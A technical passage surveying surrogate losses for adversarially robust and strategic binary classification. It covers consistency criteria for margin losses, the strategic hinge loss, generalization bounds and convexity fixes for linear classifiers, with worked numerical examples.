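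Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that this comparison settles the matter. Consider a loss φ that is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing in the margin, and tends to zero as the margin grows. Its worst-case version is consistent for adversarial error, on every population and over all measurable functions, if and only if

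lowest value of [φ(a) + φ(-a)]/2 over all scores a < φ(0).

The left side is the minimal conditional risk when the labels are even, and the right side is the cost of a zero score.

| Loss | Cost of a zero score, φ(0) | Lowest risk at even labels | Consistent on every population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
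| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The hinge loss fails because it is convex, and the average of a convex loss at the scores a and −a is never lower than the loss at zero. For the ρ-margin loss, this average falls from 1 at a = 0 to 1/2 at a = ρ.

The condition only needs to hold where positive and negative labels are equally likely, because the lowest achievable conditional risk is highest there, while a score of zero has risk φ(0) whatever the share of positive labels. If zero is suboptimal in that case, it is suboptimal at every input, and the best scores stay a fixed distance away from it. For the ρ-margin loss, that distance is at least ρ. Classifiers that approach the minimum risk therefore cannot have scores hovering around zero, as they do in the counterexamples. The theorem confirmed a conjecture of Meunier and colleagues, who had proved that shifted odd losses are calibrated but not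 that they are consistent.

### The same losses with linear classifiers

The theorem concerns all measurable functions, but a short argument covers linear classifiers whose weights may be any size. Multiply w and b by t, so that the worst-case ρ-margin loss depends on t(y f(x) - k). As t grows, the loss tends to 0 for cases that the adversary cannot reach and stays at 1 for the rest. The average loss therefore tends to the adversarial error of f. Since the average loss can never be below the adversarial error, the lowest ρ-margin risk over linear classifiers equals their lowest adversarial error. Subtracting these equal minima gives

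excess adversarial error ≤ excess ρ-margin risk,

with both measured against the best linear classifier. The hinge loss has no such limit, because scaling up the weights makes its cost on defeated cases grow indefinitely.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, which covers linear classifiers whose weights have length 1 and so cannot grow. When the weights are limited, the bound must again include minimizability gaps. For linear classifiers whose constant can reach B, Zhong proves that the excess adversarial error is at most ρ/min{B, ρ} times the sum of the excess ρ-margin risk and its minimizability gap. Zhong therefore recommends choosing ρ below B, which makes the factor 1.

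In the running example with r = 0.2, the lowest ρ-margin risk and the lowest adversarial error are both 1/2. Both gaps are also 1/2 and cancel in the full form of the bound, so minimising the ρ-margin risk leaves no excess error. For the hinge loss, the gaps were 1 and 1/2, so the bound could not rule out an excess error of 1/2, the difference between them.

The following table lists the rates from *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* for classifiers chosen from all measurable functions. Every loss that meets the φ(0) criterion has a linear bound with factor 2.62/(φ(0) - C(1/2)). For the ρ-margin loss, Frank gives a better factor of 1, the same as in the scaling argument.

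| Loss | Assumption about the population | Bound on the excess adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | None | The excess risk |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ = 1 | None | 11.3 times the excess risk |
| Hinge | Some classifier has no adversarial error | The excess risk |
| Hinge | An optimal attack keeps η at least α from 1/2 | 1.31/α times the excess risk |
| Hinge | The best robust classifier is unique and the inputs have a density | Tends to zero at a rate that depends on the population |
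| Hinge | None | No useful bound |

A smaller shift τ weakens the bound for the sigmoid, because the loss at a zero score approaches 1/2 as τ approaches zero. With τ = 0.1, the factor is about 105.

### What non-convexity costs

A loss that meets the criterion cannot be convex, so an optimiser may not find its minimum. In the running example with r = 0.2 and b = 0, the adversary can make every nonzero w misclassify both points with a strictly negative margin. The ρ-margin loss is therefore 1 on both points and does not change when w or b changes slightly. Gradient descent from there never moves, although a constant classifier would halve the loss. The shifted sigmoid has a nonzero slope everywhere, but the slope is tiny for points far on the wrong side of the boundary.

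Bad starting points are only part of the difficulty in minimising the ρ-margin loss. The lowest ρ-margin risk over linear classifiers equals their lowest adversarial error, so any method that always came close to the lowest risk would also come close to the lowest error. With r = 0, that would mean finding a nearly best linear classifier for arbitrary data, which is NP-hard. The adversarial hinge loss is easy to minimise, but its minimiser may not minimise adversarial error.

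One proposal keeps the convex loss but chooses the decision threshold after training instead of fixing it at zero. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) bound the excess error for convex losses under this approach. In the single-point population with evenly split labels, if the adversary can only move the score between -0.01 and 0.01, a threshold of -0.02 accepts everyone and cuts the adversarial error from 1 to 1/2.

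Giving up a convex loss matters less for neural networks, because training them is a non-convex problem even when the loss is convex. Zhong derives smooth losses for adversarial training that have bounds of the same kind as the ρ-margin loss, and reports better accuracy than TRADES, a leading method, on three standard image datasets, both with and without attacks. Accuracy under attack was measured against particular attack algorithms, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

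### Adversarial training when some labels are wrong

An excess-risk guarantee does not bound the lowest achievable risk. For linear classifiers, extending the margin argument for unmoved data bounds the adversarial error of the hinge minimiser directly. Let opt be the lowest adversarial error of any linear classifier through the origin. Suppose that r is measured in Euclidean distance, that inputs have length at most 1, and that every input, including the mislabelled ones, is at least γ from the best classifier's boundary, with r less than γ.

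Scale that classifier's weights to length 1/(γ - r). Each correctly labelled case then keeps a margin of at least 1 after the worst move and costs nothing. Each mistake costs at most 1 + (1 + r)/(γ - r). The hinge minimiser has a hinge risk no higher than this classifier's, so its adversarial error is at most

[1 + (1 + r)/(γ - r)] × opt.

With γ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the factor is 22. If the best classifier has an adversarial error of 1%, the minimiser's adversarial error is therefore at most 22%. The factor grows without limit as r approaches γ.

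*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) proves a guarantee of this form for adversarial training. Because the classifier is linear, the algorithm can use the exact worst move at every step. With the logistic loss and enough data, it reaches an adversarial error of order opt/(γ - r), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier results of this kind had assumed that some linear classifier separates the data perfectly.

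Usually some inputs lie near the boundary. For well-spread inputs, such as those from a log-concave distribution with identity covariance, Zou and colleagues show that adversarial training with a convex loss reaches an adversarial error of order √opt for Euclidean moves, again up to logarithmic factors. Frei and colleagues had obtained the same rate for unmoved data. But opt now includes every input within r of the boundary, because the adversary can cause all of them to be misclassified. If the inputs are spread evenly near the boundary, opt is at least of order r, so the guarantee is informative only when r is small.

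When the budget is measured in the maximum norm, the guarantee depends on the number of features d and becomes d^(1/4) √opt + d^(1/2) opt. With 10,000 features and opt = 0.0001, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A non-convex loss again does better. Zou and colleagues use a sigmoid-shaped loss whose steepness depends on r, and fix the length of the weight vector. The adversarial error is then of order opt for Euclidean moves and, in the worst case, of order d^(1/4) opt for moves in the maximum norm. These results also require the budget to be small and the best robust classifier to make few mistakes on unmoved inputs, at most of order r in the Euclidean case.

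Their loss fails the φ(0) criterion because its values at a and -a always average to its value at zero. But the criterion concerns all functions and all populations. When the weights have a fixed length, the adversary's move provides the shift, as it does for the sigmoid that Bao and colleagues studied.

Both results for well-spread inputs allow an adversary to choose which labels are wrong. If every label instead flips at random with the same probability, no assumption about the spread of the inputs is needed. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Srebro and colleagues, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a robust linear classifier in this setting, for budgets in the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and the other norms of that family. Random flips with a probability below 1/2 also satisfy the Massart condition when the true labels follow a fixed rule.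 A flip probability of 20% gives β = 0.3, as in the population with 80% positive labels.

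## Strategic shift: a hinge loss that anticipates people's responses

Against an adversary, training can use the hinge loss at the moved input, because the worst move lowers every margin by k. The same method fails for loan applicants because, unlike this adversary, they stop as soon as they reach the decision boundary. Levanon and Rosenfeld use the term "naive approach" for working out where each applicant would move and computing the ordinary hinge loss there.

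### The hinge loss at the moved input

Write x′ for a person's input after they respond to the classifier. The naive hinge loss is

max{0, 1 - y f(x′)}.

A person who moves ends up with a score of 0, so the loss is 1 for either label. Someone who moves to get a loan adds the same loss whether or not they deserve it.

If the weights change slightly, the boundary shifts, the person moves to the new boundary instead, and the loss is still 1. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* points out that the gradient then carries no information about the people who move. Their loss changes only when they start or stop moving, and then it jumps, which gradient descent cannot detect in advance. With k = 1, a person with label -1 and a score of -0.99 moves and has a loss of 1, while one with a score of -1.01 stays put and has a loss of 0.

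In the running example, this sends training in the wrong direction. Suppose w is fixed at (3, 4), so that k = 1, and b starts at 0. The person with label -1 moves, and so contributes nothing to the gradient. The person with label +1 has a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5, which falls as b rises. Gradient descent therefore raises b to 0.5, where the classifier accepts both people as they are and the strategic error is still 1/2.

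Lowering b to -1 would have brought the strategic error to zero. The positive person would score -0.5 and move to get the loan, while the negative person would score -1.5, too low to make moving worthwhile. But the average naive loss is 0.5 at both b = 0.5 and b = -1, so even minimising it perfectly would not favour the better classifier.

The naive loss is still an upper bound on the strategic error, because it is the ordinary hinge loss at the input the classifier actually receives, but it is a poor guide for training.

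Levanon and Rosenfeld describe the same problem in terms of margins. When several linear classifiers get every training case right, a support vector machine picks the one whose smallest margin is largest, relative to the length of the weights, because wide margins tend to carry over to new cases. Once anyone moves, this naive margin cannot be above zero. In the running example, every b between -1.5 and -0.5 gives both people the right decision after they respond, and the naive margin is exactly zero for all of them, even though at b = -0.51 the negative person can almost move far enough to get a loan, while at b = -1 there is room to spare on both sides.

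### Measuring the margin from the original input

The distance from an input to the decision boundary is also the distance to the nearest input that gets the other decision. Levanon and Rosenfeld adapt this second description by measuring how far a person's original input is from the nearest original input whose owner would get the other decision after responding.

Since everyone with an original score above -k ends up with a yes, the boundary that people effectively face is f(x) = -k, which lies a distance r from the classifier's own boundary, on its negative side. An input is |f(x) + k|/‖w‖* away from it. Multiplying by ‖w‖* converts this distance into score, and attaching a sign for whether the final decision is right gives the strategic margin, y(f(x) + k). Putting that into the hinge loss gives the strategic hinge loss:

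max{0, 1 - y(f(x) + k)}.

In the running example with b = 0, the positive person is 0.1 from the classifier's boundary and 0.3 from the effective one. Their strategic margin is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so their loss is 0. The negative person is between the two boundaries, 0.1 from each, so their strategic margin is -0.5 and their loss is 1.5. The average loss is 0.75.

The table shows how the two losses change with b when w = (3, 4).

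| b | Strategic error | Average naive hinge loss | Average strategic hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| -0.4 | 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| -1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As b moves from 0 to a value that gives a perfect classifier, the naive loss rises almost to 1 and then drops suddenly, while the strategic hinge loss falls steadily. Doubling w and b in the last row, to w = (6, 8) and b = -2, makes both strategic margins 1 and brings the strategic hinge loss to zero. The naive loss stays at 0.5 because the positive person still has to move.

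The strategic hinge loss reflects how easily a person reached the boundary, which the naive loss does not. Levanon and Rosenfeld show that it equals the naive loss after the score following the move is increased by the amount the unused budget could still have added. The negative person at b = 0 uses half of the 0.2 budget. The remaining 0.1 could have raised the score by another 0.5, so the loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

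The formula does not contain x′, so training does not have to compute anyone's response or differentiate through it. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) adopts the loss partly for this reason, in a setting where a move can also change a person's true label. The loss is still not convex.

Equivalently, the strategic hinge loss of a classifier with constant b is the ordinary hinge loss of the same classifier with constant b + k. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove the corresponding fact about decisions. If a bank lowers the constant of any linear classifier by k, each person who has had the chance to respond gets the same decision that the original classifier would have given them without a response. The strategic error of the lowered classifier therefore equals the ordinary error of the original one, which is why lowering b from 0 to -1 removes the error in the running example.

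### What the shift depends on

In Levanon and Rosenfeld's basic model, getting a yes instead of a no is worth 2 and the cost of moving is the Euclidean distance. The budget is therefore 2, so the shift is twice the Euclidean length of w. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace this shift with r‖w‖*, which covers other norms and features that are not equally easy to change. A feature that is easier to change counts for more in the dual norm, because people can move further along it with the same budget.

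The same approach works for some costs that are not norms. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost that is a fixed amount per unit for raising each feature and zero for lowering one. With non-negative weights, people who move put all their effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. Suppose the weights are (3, 4), a unit of the first feature costs 1, a unit of the second costs 2, and a loan is worth 0.2. Spending 0.2 on the first feature raises the score by 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the second, so the shift is 0.6. The paper proves that exactly the people within this shift of the boundary move, and that they stop on the boundary.

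The cost of moving affects the loss only through the number k, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also define a k-shifted strategic hinge loss, which uses the same formula with any chosen value of k. For a fixed classifier, raising k never increases the loss on a positive case or decreases it on a negative one.

### Applicants and adversaries in one formula

The strategic and adversarial losses are both instances of a more general formula. Let z be the decision that a person wants, either +1 or -1. Someone who wants a yes can raise the score by up to k, and someone who wants a no can lower it by up to k. Levanon and Rosenfeld's general loss for this case is

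max{0, 1 - y(f(x) + zk)}.

Loan applicants always want to be approved, so z = 1, which gives the strategic hinge loss. An adversary wants the wrong decision, so z = -y. Because y² = 1, the shift term is then -y × (-y)k = k, and the formula becomes the adversarial hinge loss, max{0, 1 - y f(x) + k}.

In Levanon and Rosenfeld's model, moving lowers the adversary's utility, so the adversary moves only as far as needed to change the decision. An adversary trying to maximize the hinge loss moves as far as the budget allows. The formula is the same for both because it depends on how far the adversary could move, not on where it stops.

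People can also want the correct decision, as when someone uses a recommendation system. Then z = y, and moving can only help the classifier. Levanon and Rosenfeld call such a task incentive-aligned if some classifier does at least as well after people respond as the best classifier does on unmoved inputs. They also consider people who have to guess which decision is correct for them and are sometimes wrong.

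The table gives the losses in the running example with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and k = 1.

| What people want | z | Loss at the positive point | Loss at the negative point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A yes | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The wrong decision | -y | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The correct decision | y | 0 | 0 |

### Why the loss bounds the strategic error

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the strategic hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the final decision is wrong. Since the loss is never negative, its average is at least the strategic error. The proof treats the two labels separately because the shift raises the loss for one and lowers it for the other.

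Take a person with label -1. The final decision is wrong only if the score after the response, f(x′), is at least 0. No response raises the score by more than k, so f(x) + k is at least f(x′), and the loss satisfies

1 + f(x) + k ≥ 1 + f(x′) ≥ 1.

The middle expression is the naive loss, so for negative cases the strategic hinge loss is never smaller than the naive one.

This comparison fails for a person with label +1. If that person moves, the naive loss is 1, but the strategic hinge loss is less than 1. The proof therefore uses the person's response directly. The final decision is wrong only if the person gets a no. In that case, they could not have profitably moved to get a yes, so their original score must be -k or less. Then f(x) + k is at most 0, and the strategic hinge loss, 1 - (f(x) + k), is at least 1.

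In the running example with b = 0, the bound is 0.75 and the strategic error is 0.5. Doubling the weights raises the bound to 1, even though the ordinary hinge loss then no longer reflects the mistake.

The argument for positive cases holds only if people move whenever moving benefits them. Suppose a person with a positive label has a score of -0.5 and k = 1. The strategic hinge loss is 0.5, which assumes the person will move and get the loan. If they don't move, the decision is wrong, and the loss is below the error of 1. The bound can therefore fail for positive cases if the budget is too large, and for negative cases if it is too small.

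The adversarial hinge loss is safer in this respect because it bounds the error however people move within the budget, including when they don't move at all, and overstating the budget only loosens the bound. But it averages 1.5 in the running example, so it guarantees nothing there. When the cost of moving is uncertain, a less conservative option is to take the largest strategic hinge loss over a set of plausible costs.

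### From the training sample to the population

The bound so far concerns the average loss over the whole population, but a learner sees only a sample. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that with probability at least 1 - δ,

strategic error ≤ average strategic hinge loss on the training set + [B(4X + r) + 3√ln(1/δ)]/√n.

Here n is the number of training cases, drawn independently and recorded before anyone moves, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. X is the greatest length of any input, and B is the greatest length allowed for the weights. Both limits must hold in the Euclidean norm, and also in the norm that the cost determines for the inputs and its dual norm for the weights.

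The bound holds simultaneously for every classifier within the limit on the weights, so it covers whichever classifier training returns, even if the optimiser has not found the minimum. It also holds simultaneously for every cost in a set chosen in advance.

With X = 1, B = 5, r = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 5 × 4.2 + 3 × 1.73, or about 26.2. With 10,000 training cases, the extra term is 0.26, so a training loss of 0.1 guarantees only that the strategic error is below about 36%. Reducing the extra term to 0.05 takes about 275,000 cases.

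Someone who knows r can get a much tighter guarantee by setting aside 10,000 fresh, unmoved cases, comparing their scores with -k, and counting how many final decisions would be wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true strategic error is then at most 1.2 percentage points above the observed share of wrong decisions, with 95% probability. The theorem still helps explain why lowering the training loss should lower the error on new people.

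### The missing norm term

Levanon and Rosenfeld had published a similar bound in 2022, but its proof contained an error. Both proofs use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Each training case is assigned a fair coin flip, +1 or -1. The complexity is the best agreement that any function in the class achieves with the flips, averaged over all possible flips. A class that can match random flips closely can also fit chance patterns in the training sample.

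The shifted score has two parts, w·x and r‖w‖*. Levanon and Rosenfeld bounded the contribution of w·x correctly. The second part is the same for every training case, so its agreement with the coin flips is r‖w‖* times the average of the flips. Levanon and Rosenfeld set this contribution to zero because heads and tails balance out on average.

But the weights are chosen after the flips. The best choice is the largest permitted weights when heads are in the majority, which makes the product positive, and zero weights when tails are, which makes it zero. The average over all flips is therefore positive. The sum of n flips is typically of size √n, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that the missing contribution is at most Br/(2√n). The final bound doubles this, which gives the term Br/√n.

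In the numerical example, this term adds only 0.01 to the bound when n = 10,000. It matters more when the budget is large compared with the inputs. The same correction works when each person's preferred decision z is fixed in advance, so it also covers the adversarial version of the loss.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also state a bound for much more general responses, but its proof has a similar gap. The proof treats the sign of each final decision as fixed before the flips, although that sign also depends on the classifier. The 2024 correction does not extend to this theorem.

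The corrected proof leaves the constant b implicit. If b ranges from -b₀ to b₀, the coin-flip argument adds at most 2b₀/√n to the bound. The stated bound already covers this addition when b₀ is at most BX, because its term 4BX is twice as large as the standard argument requires.

### Experiments with simulated responses

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the loss in two sets of experiments, averaging the results over 30 random repetitions. In both sets, a formula determined people's responses, so the experiments did not test whether real people would respond that way.

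The first set used artificial data with two features, 25 training cases and 1,250 test cases from each distribution. In the easier version of the strategic task, the centres of the positive and negative groups were 11 units apart and people could move up to 2 units. With all the training cases, the strategic and naive losses both reached nearly the best possible accuracy, but the strategic loss reached it with fewer cases. Levanon and Rosenfeld found the same pattern when people wanted the correct decision and when they acted as adversaries.

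A harder strategic task kept the same budget but placed the centres only 4.5 units apart. The naive loss never reached the best accuracy, regardless of the number of training cases. Its training accuracy ruled out overfitting as the cause, which suggests that the optimisation failed.

This is reasonable evidence for the strategic loss, but not a clean test of the naive one. The exact response has jumps, so Levanon and Rosenfeld trained the naive version with a smooth approximation. For people within reach of the boundary, the approximation moves the input only 50% to 73% of the way there. These people's scores therefore did not become exactly zero during training, and some of the difficulty may have come from the approximation.

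The second set of experiments used real ratings from a shopping data set with 290 users and 300 coats. The system had to predict whether a user would like a coat. Each simulated user could alter their own features to make its predictions more accurate on n coats they had already tried, so these experiments concern cooperation rather than attempts to game the system.

The strategic loss has no simple formula in this setting. Levanon and Rosenfeld made it tractable by assuming that users choose their changes to minimise a squared loss on their past ratings. They then simulated users who minimised this squared loss and others who minimised a hinge or logistic loss instead.

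| Simulated users | Coats already tried | Gain in accuracy over the ordinary hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, as the system assumed | 12 | 5.7 points |
| Squared loss, as the system assumed | 24 | 6.4 points |
| Hinge or logistic loss | 12 | 3.8 points |

With the hinge and logistic users, the gains levelled off after 12 coats. The improvement was smaller but did not disappear when the model of how people respond was mildly wrong. All three types of user had the same goal and the same information, so the experiment does not test what happens when the model is seriously wrong about what people want or how much they will do to get it.

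*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* gives a more direct comparison for the case where everyone wants a yes, again with simulated responses. On artificial data with two features, a classifier trained with an ordinary loss was right 62.9% of the time after people moved, compared with 88.4% for one trained with the strategic hinge loss. The ordinary classifier's errors were false positives, while the strategic classifier's were false negatives.

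## Minimising the strategic hinge loss when the cost of moving is known

A small strategic hinge loss guarantees a small strategic error, but training still has to find a classifier with a small loss. A standard solver can minimise the adversarial hinge loss because that loss is convex in w and b. The strategic hinge loss, however, is convex only for people with a negative label.

For a negative label, the two losses are identical. For a positive label, the strategic hinge loss is

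max{0, 1 - w·x - b - r‖w‖*}.

Here the norm has a minus sign, which gives the expression a peak at w = 0. Suppose there is one feature, with r = 0.2 and b fixed at 0. A person at x = 0.1 with a positive label has a loss of 0 when w = 5 and 0.5 when w = -5. If the loss were convex, it would be at most 0.25 at the midpoint, w = 0, but it is 1 there. Larger weights of either sign help this person because a move can then raise the score by more.

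A peak like this can stop an optimiser from reaching a better classifier. Suppose 90% of the population is at x = 0.1 with label +1 and 10% is at x = -0.5 with label -1, still with b = 0. At w = 3.33, the average strategic hinge loss is zero and everyone gets the right decision. But gradient descent from any negative w ends at w = -10, where the average loss is 0.8 and the classifier accepts everyone. To reach w = 3.33, it would have to pass through w = 0, where the loss rises to 1.

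### A penalty that restores convexity

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty of λr‖w‖* to the average loss. Let p be the share of people with a positive label. If we divide the penalty among the positive cases, the loss of each becomes

max{(λ/p) r‖w‖*, 1 - w·x - b + (λ/p - 1) r‖w‖*}.

When λ is at least p, no norm in this expression has a negative coefficient, so the objective is convex for any choice of norm and any population. A smaller λ is not enough if b can take any value. When b is low enough, every positive case has a loss above zero and every negative case has a loss of zero, so the norm's total coefficient is (λ - p)r, which is negative when λ is less than p.

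In the example, p = 0.9 and the penalty is 0.18|w|. Adding this penalty removes the false minimum at w = -10 and leaves the minimum at w = 3.33.

An ordinary Euclidean penalty, λr‖w‖₂, may have to be far larger, because it ignores differences in how costly the features are to change. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe these differences with a matrix Σ, and measure a move δ by the norm of Σ^(1/2)δ. Their appendix proves that the objective can be convex only if

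λ ≥ p‖Σ^(-1/2)‖₂,

where the last factor is the most that Σ^(-1/2) can stretch a vector. Suppose that half the labels are positive, and that a unit of the second feature costs a hundredth as much as a unit of the first. With Euclidean distance, the dual norm is √(w₁² + (100w₂)²), and λ must be at least 50. With the dual-norm penalty, 0.5 is enough. The theorem in the body of the paper gives a different constant, ‖Σ^(-1)‖₂, which would be 10,000 here, but the proof in the appendix supports only the smaller one.

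Even 50 is not enough in this example. Hold w₁ at 1, let w₂ vary around zero, and choose b so low that only positive cases have a loss. Apart from a linear term and the common factor r, the objective is then

λ√(1 + w₂²) - 0.5√(1 + 10,000w₂²).

Its second derivative at w₂ = 0 is λ - 5,000, so the Euclidean penalty needs a λ of at least 5,000.

Support vector machines usually penalise the squared length of w instead, and Levanon and Rosenfeld do the same with the strategic hinge loss. However large its weight, this penalty cannot make the objective convex in w and b together, because the squared length is flat at w = 0 and so cannot cancel the loss's peak there.

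A drawback of the dual-norm penalty is that it can change which classifier is best. In the running example, two equally likely people are at (0.1, 0.05) and (-0.1, -0.05). If the budget rises to r = 0.25, the weights (8, 4) with b = -2.24 have zero strategic hinge loss, but with λ = 1/2 the penalty is 1.12. Setting w = 0 and b = 0 gives a loss of 1 and no penalty, for a total of 1, the lowest value the penalised objective can take. The minimiser therefore ignores the features and has a strategic error of 1/2, although a perfect classifier exists.

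Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that one can drop the penalty after training. The resulting classifier's unpenalised loss still bounds its strategic error, but the bound will be weak if the penalty has pushed training towards a poor classifier.

### Moving the shift into the constant

When everyone has the same known budget and b is free and unpenalised, there is a simpler method. It uses the fact that each person's strategic hinge loss under a classifier with constant b is their ordinary hinge loss under the same weights with constant

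b' = b + k, where k = r‖w‖*.

Averaging over people shows that the strategic hinge risk at (w, b) equals the ordinary hinge risk at (w, b'), on any training set and in any population.

If (w, b') minimises the ordinary hinge risk, then (w, b' - k) minimises the strategic hinge risk. So one can train an ordinary hinge classifier on unmoved data, compute k from its weights, and lower its constant by k. An applicant then needs w·x to be higher by k to be accepted without moving. The same holds with a penalty on w alone, because w is the same in both problems.

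The change of variables also shows that every local minimum of the strategic risk is global, even though this risk is not convex in its original variables. Each pair (w, b) corresponds to exactly one pair (w, b'), and small changes in one produce small changes in the other. A local minimum of the strategic risk therefore corresponds to a local minimum of the ordinary risk. Because the ordinary risk is convex, that minimum is global, and so is the corresponding minimum of the strategic risk.

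At w = -10, changing w alone raises the average loss in both directions, so the point is a local minimum. It is no longer one when b can also vary. Moving to w = -9 and b = 0.1 lowers the average loss from 0.8 to 0.74, and a downhill path continues from there to zero loss.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove in an appendix that lowering the constant by k preserves everyone's decision, and therefore the zero-one error, though they do not draw the conclusion above about the hinge loss. Anyone whose original score was zero or more now has a score of at least -k, so they are already accepted or close enough to move. Anyone whose original score was negative now has a score below -k and cannot profitably reach the boundary.

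The only exception is a person whose original score was exactly zero, who would have to spend the full value of acceptance to move. Under Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's convention, this person does not move. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the person does, and prove the equivalence without exceptions for their per-unit cost. They also show that lowering the constant of the best ordinary linear classifier in this way gives the best strategic one. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, describe the same shift for Euclidean costs, and note that linearly separable data remain separable after people respond. The argument requires a straight boundary, because people move in different directions when the boundary is curved.

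Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that their zero-one result does not justify minimising a proxy loss on unmoved data and then lowering the constant. They say this is why the strategic hinge loss is needed. The result shows that two classifiers make the same decisions, but a proxy loss also depends on the scores, so two classifiers with equal errors can have different losses.

The step can fail with the naive hinge loss, which is computed at the moved inputs. In the running example with r = 0.2, the ordinary classifier with w = (6, 8) and a constant of 0 has zero hinge loss. Lowering its constant by k = 2 gives a classifier with zero strategic error but a naive hinge loss of 0.5, so minimising the ordinary hinge loss is not the same as minimising the naive one. The strategic hinge loss of the lowered classifier, however, equals the ordinary hinge loss of the original for each person, which supplies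 the step that the zero-one result lacks. The same substitution works for the logistic loss and any other function of y(f(x) + k).

Because of this equality, the strategic hinge loss has the same strengths and weaknesses as the ordinary one, including the guarantees from margins and the failures with outlying points. Its minimiser can therefore still have a high error. If people in the four-point example can move by 0.2, the strategic hinge minimiser is f(x) = -x - 0.2. Its strategic error is 90%, the same as the ordinary minimiser's error on unmoved data, while the best linear classifier still achieves 10%.

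The equivalence also suggests that an ordinary classifier with its threshold raised by k would be a better baseline for experiments. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, for example, compares the strategic hinge loss with an ordinary classifier whose threshold is unchanged. Such a comparison shows that anticipating movement helps, but not that a special loss is needed, because the ordinary classifier might have done just as well with the raised threshold.

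In the new variables, the objective with the dual-norm penalty becomes the ordinary hinge risk plus λr‖w‖*, which is convex for any λ ≥ 0. It has the same form as the worst-case hinge loss against an adversary who can move people by λr on average. The penalty may still be useful for protecting against such an adversary, but with one known cost and a free constant, the objective is convex without it.

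### Where the substitution stops working

The constant b has to be free because the substitution changes it by an amount k that depends on w. Some software treats b as one more weight and penalises its square. In the new variables this penalty is (b' - k)², so training an ordinary classifier with the penalty b'² solves a different problem.

A limit on b causes a similar difficulty. If b must lie between -1 and 1, then b' must lie between k - 1 and k + 1, a range that moves as w changes. The permitted pairs (w, b') do not form a convex set, so false minima can return. Fixing b at 0 is an extreme case of this, and it produced the false minimum at w = -10. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld search a bounded set of classifiers and include the constant in the bound, so lowering the constant of an ordinary classifier gives their minimiser only if the result stays inside that set.

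Differences between people's budgets are a harder problem. Suppose person i has budget rᵢ, and let b' = b + r₀‖w‖* for some reference budget r₀. The loss becomes

max{0, 1 - y(w·x + b' + (rᵢ - r₀)‖w‖*)}.

For a positive label, this term is convex when rᵢ is at most r₀, and for a negative label, when rᵢ is at least r₀. If the largest budget among people with positive labels is no larger than the smallest among people with negative labels, choosing r₀ between those two values makes the objective convex. Otherwise, some qualified applicants can move farther than some unqualified ones, and no choice of r₀ makes every term convex.

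*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) uses the same condition in a result about zero-one error. It studies how hard it is to find a linear classifier that makes no mistakes on the training data after people respond, assuming one exists. An efficient algorithm exists if everyone has the same norm-based cost function and everyone with a negative label wants a positive decision at least as much as anyone with a positive label does. The problem is NP-hard if preferences can be arbitrary, even with squared Euclidean cost, or if preferences meet the condition but each person has a different norm.

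When people have different norms, it can also be impossible to generalise from a sample. Sundaram and colleagues measure the flexibility of a class of classifiers by the size of the largest group of people for whom it can produce every possible combination of final decisions. For linear classifiers on d features, this number is d + 1 if everyone shares one norm, the same as when nobody moves. If each person has their own norm, it can be infinite even with two features, and then no fixed number of training cases is enough for every population.

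In this notation, positive cases have a budget of -r and negative cases a budget of r when there is an adversary. Setting r₀ = 0 satisfies the condition for convexity, but no single constant cancels both shifts, so the adversarial problem is not equivalent to the ordinary one. In the running example with r = 0.2, the lowest strategic error of any linear classifier is 0, while the lowest adversarial error is 1/2.

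If there are several possible costs of moving, each gives its own k, and changing b can cancel only one of them. The dual-norm penalty is more useful here because the λ that ensures convexity depends on the share of positive labels, not on the cost.

### What qualified people pay

Raising the threshold by k preserves the original classifier's decisions, but some people now have to move to be accepted. Let s be a person's score under the original classifier. If s is at least k, the person is accepted without moving. If s is between 0 and k, they have to move a distance of (k - s)/‖w‖*. If s is negative, they would have to move farther than acceptance is worth to them, so they stay where they are.

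The only people who move are therefore those whom the original classifier would have accepted as they were. If that classifier is accurate, most of them are qualified. For those who only just qualified, the cost of moving is nearly equal to the value of acceptance.

In the running example with r = 0.2, the ordinary hinge classifier with the smallest weights that give zero loss has w = (8, 4) and b = 0. The shift is 1.79, so the strategic version has b = -1.79. This gives the positive person a score of -0.79, so they have to move 0.088, or 44% of their budget, to be accepted. With the same weights and b = -0.8, the positive person would be accepted without moving, and the negative person would still be just out of reach.

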